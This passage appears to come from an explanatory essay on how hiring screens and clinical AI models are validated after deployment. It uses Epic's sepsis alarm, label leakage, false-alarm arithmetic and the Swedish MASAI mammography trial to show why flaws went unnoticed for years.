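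The Guidelines offer little help with this. They state, in the Code of Federal Regulations, that there are "no absolutes" about when a validity study is out of date, and tell employers to consider changes in the job and the labour market. Changes in the screen were less of a concern in 1978, when a test stayed the same until a new edition was printed. Frequent updates also weaken section 5J, because an employer could always have a study in progress while every study covered a version it no longer used.

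A vendor's assurance that the new scores are almost the same as the old ones would be weaker evidence than it sounds. If the old version had a validity of 0.25 and the old and new scores have a correlation of 0.95, the new validity could be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.54. About a tenth of the variation in the new scores is unrelated to the old scores, and that tenth could be strongly related to performance in either direction. With a correlation of 0.99, the range is still 0.11 to 0.38. Such extremes are unlikely after an ordinary update, but the correlation alone can't rule them out.

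The firm can do better by having the new version score the original applications of those 123 people. It already knows how they performed, so it can calculate the validity directly. This takes an afternoon instead of two and a half years, provided the firm kept the applications. But it is another backtest, and it covers only the people whom the older versions selected.

Interviews are harder to reuse because the transcripts contain answers to the old version's questions. A new version might have asked something else after the first reply, and nobody knows what the applicant would have said. If the vendor will keep the old interviewer running, the firm can send it a random tenth of applicants and compare the two groups later. A call centre company that interviews tens of thousands of people could learn a lot this way. A firm that hires four people a week would get only about 20 hires a year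 from the old interviewer.

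## Clinical prediction models and triage tools tested after deployment

One of the most widely used sepsis alarms in the US had been on sale for about three years before a large outside test showed how poorly it worked. A bad clinical model should come to light in its first few months, because a large hospital treats tens of thousands of people a year and, for many dangerous conditions, knows within days who developed them. The outside test needed little more than ordinary hospital records.

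### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. About one in three people who die in a US hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague.

Epic Systems sells electronic record software to many US hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a new risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

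*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, which had no part in building it. The AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model alerted staff on 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Random alerts on 18% of stays would have missed about 82% of cases, so the model did better than chance but much worse than advertised.

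### How doctors' suspicions can flatter a model

Much of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted on it, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model had in effect learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis and when.

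Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and doctors recognise it in 70 of them. The doctors order tests and antibiotics for those 70, and the hospital bills for sepsis. A model that reacts to those orders flags 65 of the 70, but only 5 of the 30 patients whom the doctors missed and who most needed an alarm. The model catches 93% of the cases identified by billing codes, but 70% of all cases.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They scored the model three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions:

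| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff had also ordered any test or treatment for it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. About 5% of all the patients had sepsis, so staff could have picked patients at random and been right as often. Some of the drop in performance is unavoidable, since earlier predictions are based on less data. But in 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a test or treatment before the criteria were met, so a hospital that counts predictions made after those orders mostly measures its own doctors' judgment. Researchers call this *label leakage*. It resembles look-ahead bias in investment backtests, because in both cases the score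 uses information that arrives too late to be useful.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 result in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

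The objection about the threshold is weak. A score of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than the 67% of cases missed at 6. The 183 patients are a better argument, because they had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. But finding them took 6,971 alerts, or 38 for each patient. Singh told Malcom that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently.

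Hospitals kept installing the model after the critique appeared in 2021. Harris Health in Houston began using it in December 2022. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to Harris Health's two emergency departments in 2023. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis began, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

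### Version 2 and the arithmetic of false alarms

Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that, according to company documents, the new version used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on antibiotic orders. In the documents, Epic also recommended training the algorithm on each hospital's own data.

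These changes helped. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Counting only predictions made before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis lowered the range only slightly (0.80 to 0.90), so most of the leakage seems to have gone.

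Most alerts were still false. The share of alerts that are right is the *positive predictive value* (PPV). If p is the share of patients who have the condition, then

PPV = (p × sensitivity) / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the model leaves alone. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of the sepsis cases they counted. Here is what their rounded figures imply for 10,000 encounters at three of the sites:

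| Health system | AUROC | Sepsis cases | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 410 | 246 | 1,630 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 640 | 384 | 1,123 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 180 | 108 | 393 | 22% |

In Michigan, the model wrongly flags only 17% of patients without sepsis, but there are 23 such patients for every one with sepsis. If half of the patients had sepsis, the same model would have a PPV of 78%. AUROC doesn't account for how common the condition is, which is why Cleveland has the best AUROC in the table but a lower PPV than Oregon.

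A low PPV can be acceptable when checking an alert is quick and a missed case may be fatal. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check an alert, each case found at Michigan would take about 76 minutes, which seems worthwhile. But the model also didn't cover every case. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour, who made up 30% of Michigan's cases. Catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

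The alerts may also have affected the results, because staff could see them. The definition of sepsis required an order for a culture and antibiotics, so a false alarm that prompted both could help cause a patient without sepsis to be recorded as a case. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch to version 2, which suggests that this effect was small. The definition also left out untreated patients with sepsis.

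### One AUROC for each stay, another for each prediction

When a model gives a new score every 15 minutes, its AUROC can depend on how the scores are evaluated. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, calculated it in two ways for version 2, using 31,951 stays in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86 using one score per stay, but 0.62 when they evaluated the predictions hour by hour.

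The first method uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients who never had it. A false alarm on day two is therefore not counted if the patient gets sepsis on day five. Patients without sepsis also went home after a median of 4.7 hours, which left little time for false alarms. The second method measures, hour by hour, how often a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse wants to know. By that measure, there were 24 false alerts for every correct one. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, staff spend more than four hours checking alerts for each correct one.

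The 0.62 that Tuttle and colleagues found may be unusually low. They tested the untuned model and compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so giving higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins, did not improve the model's result. Wong and colleagues tested versions tuned to each site and got 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over a 12-hour horizon. False alarms were about equally common in the two studies, with a PPV of 3% to 5% in one and 4% in the other.

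Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for several hours to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. A hospital therefore has to test alerts as its staff will receive them, with repeats silenced.

None of this evidence shows whether patients live longer. One before-and-after study found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after an alert based on Epic's model was introduced. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate among sepsis patients even if the alert saves no one.

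### Other models that did worse than promised

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, collected 22 outside tests of Epic's models, covering 2.3 million patients:

| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Average AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
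| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model performed almost exactly as Epic said it would, so not every vendor's figure is inflated, but a buyer can't tell from the figure which ones are. Averages also hide large differences between sites. In one network of nine hospitals, the sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

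The end-of-life model's performance depended heavily on the patient group. At the same threshold, it flagged 23% of the people who died in a general population aged 65 and over, and 63% of those who died in a group with advanced cancer. It wrongly flagged 2% of survivors in the first group and 30% in the second. Epic told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the review mostly covered first-generation models and that the company already advises customers to validate and tune models locally.

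A model can also predict its target well and still do harm because the target is wrong. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The score used each patient's predicted cost as a proxy for how ill they would be. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because they have worse access to care, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing this disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

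The researchers found this fault by comparing the scores with the patients' health. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not have exposed it, even with more years of data. A hiring agent would have the same fault if it predicted salary as a proxy for performance in a firm that underpays some of its best people.

### What tests of AI triage have measured

Triage is hardest when all the patients look ill, and AI tools seem to do worse there too. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 of Epic's sepsis model silently on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. Its AUROC was 0.74 among patients whom emergency staff had placed in the most urgent category. It was 0.95 in a much less urgent category, where there was less need to sort patients, since only 30 of 25,534 developed sepsis.

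Some narrower tools have done well with nobody checking them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial of a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. Among 900 people, it correctly flagged 87.2% of those with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it. Doctors can confirm these diagnoses at once, so the researchers didn't have to wait to see whether patients lost their sight.

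Adding a person doesn't always help. In another trial in the same review, doctors working through written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%. A hospital therefore can't predict how well its doctors will do with a tool from how well the tool does by itself.

### A screening trial that waited

The Swedish mammography trial MASAI was designed from the start to wait for a late outcome. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. If a tenth of mammograms are read twice, 100 mammograms require 110 readings instead of 200. That is a 45% reduction, close to the 44% the trial reported.

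In early results, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other. A higher count can be misleading, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused trouble and a radiologist reading alone might miss dangerous ones. The trial therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, and which tend to be more aggressive.

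This took almost five years. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women at random to one group or the other, and it followed each for two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
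| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's goal of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, but it did not show that the rate was lower. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other.

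The rise in sensitivity is also weaker evidence than it looks. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. If all the extra cancers found with AI had been harmless and the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. The AI group had roughly 74 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, many of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some perhaps never. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, so its results don't show how many belong in each category.

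Still, the trial gives good grounds for using AI in this way. AI halved most of the reading work without a large increase in missed cancers, the main danger. Results from ordinary practice also support this use. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings in Denmark's programme after it introduced AI. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

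MASAI used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara, which was out of date by the time the interval cancers had appeared. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on old mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were nearly the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. A clinic that judged the update by the cancers it already finds would have seen clear progress, although the interval cancers suggested almost none.

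Some harm may take even longer to appear. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors' detection rate for growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had got used to working with it. This is a single study with no control group. However, a trial that compares only patients with and without AI would not detect such an effect.

### Why it took years to find out

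Sepsis develops within hours or days, so waiting for outcomes can't explain the delay. Michigan recorded 2,552 cases in ten and a half months, or about 240 a month. An AUROC estimated from that many cases has a standard error of about 0.02, so one month of records would have been enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.63 from 0.76, the low end of Epic's range.

The model is proprietary, which was one obstacle to testing it independently. Epic told Jercich that its customers had "complete transparency", but the documents Patel and colleagues cite for Epic's own figures require institutional access. A researcher without a hospital's cooperation could not check the model or Epic's claims about it. Customers who had already installed the model were best placed to test it, but they had little reason to publish poor results for an alarm they were using.

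No one was required to check the tools, either. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Each hospital could assume that the vendor or another hospital had checked. Publication added further delay. Version 2 came out in 2022, but the four-system study wasn't published until February 2026. By then, 731 hospitals had been using version 2 since at least the previous August, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

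The last obstacle was disagreement about what sepsis is. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same visits and the same scores:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The gap was larger for the original model, which scored 0.63 in Michigan and 0.83 in a study that used billing codes, although the hospitals and the definitions both differed. A vendor and its critics can therefore disagree for years even if both report honest figures. The remedy is to choose the definition before seeing any scores, as with the criterion for a hiring screen.

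### What regulators require after deployment

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates software that counts as a medical device. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and hospitals have reporting duties too. The agency can order follow-up studies of some higher-risk devices and approve a developer's planned updates to an AI model in advance. But a 2016 law removed some decision-support software from its authority, mainly tools whose reasoning a clinician can check independently. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* asks what standards developers should use for products the agency doesn't review, and where hospitals should report problems with AI.

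Incident reports work well for a pump that stops, but badly for a model that misses two thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors miss cases too, and nobody can point to a particular patient who died because the model raised no alarm. Someone has to count all the cases together to find the fault.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation comes closer to requiring that count. Manufacturers must report serious incidents and also collect and analyse data on how a device performs for as long as it is in use. The EU AI Act classes emergency triage systems as high-risk and will add a monitoring duty for them, but this won't apply until December 2027, the same date as the Act's rules on hiring software.

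Neither system generally requires hospitals to test a model on their own patients before relying on it. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals run the model silently first and budget for checks afterwards. A hospital as busy as Michigan's could get a useful answer about a sepsis model in a month, while one with 20 cases a month would need a year, or would have to pool results with eleven similar hospitals.
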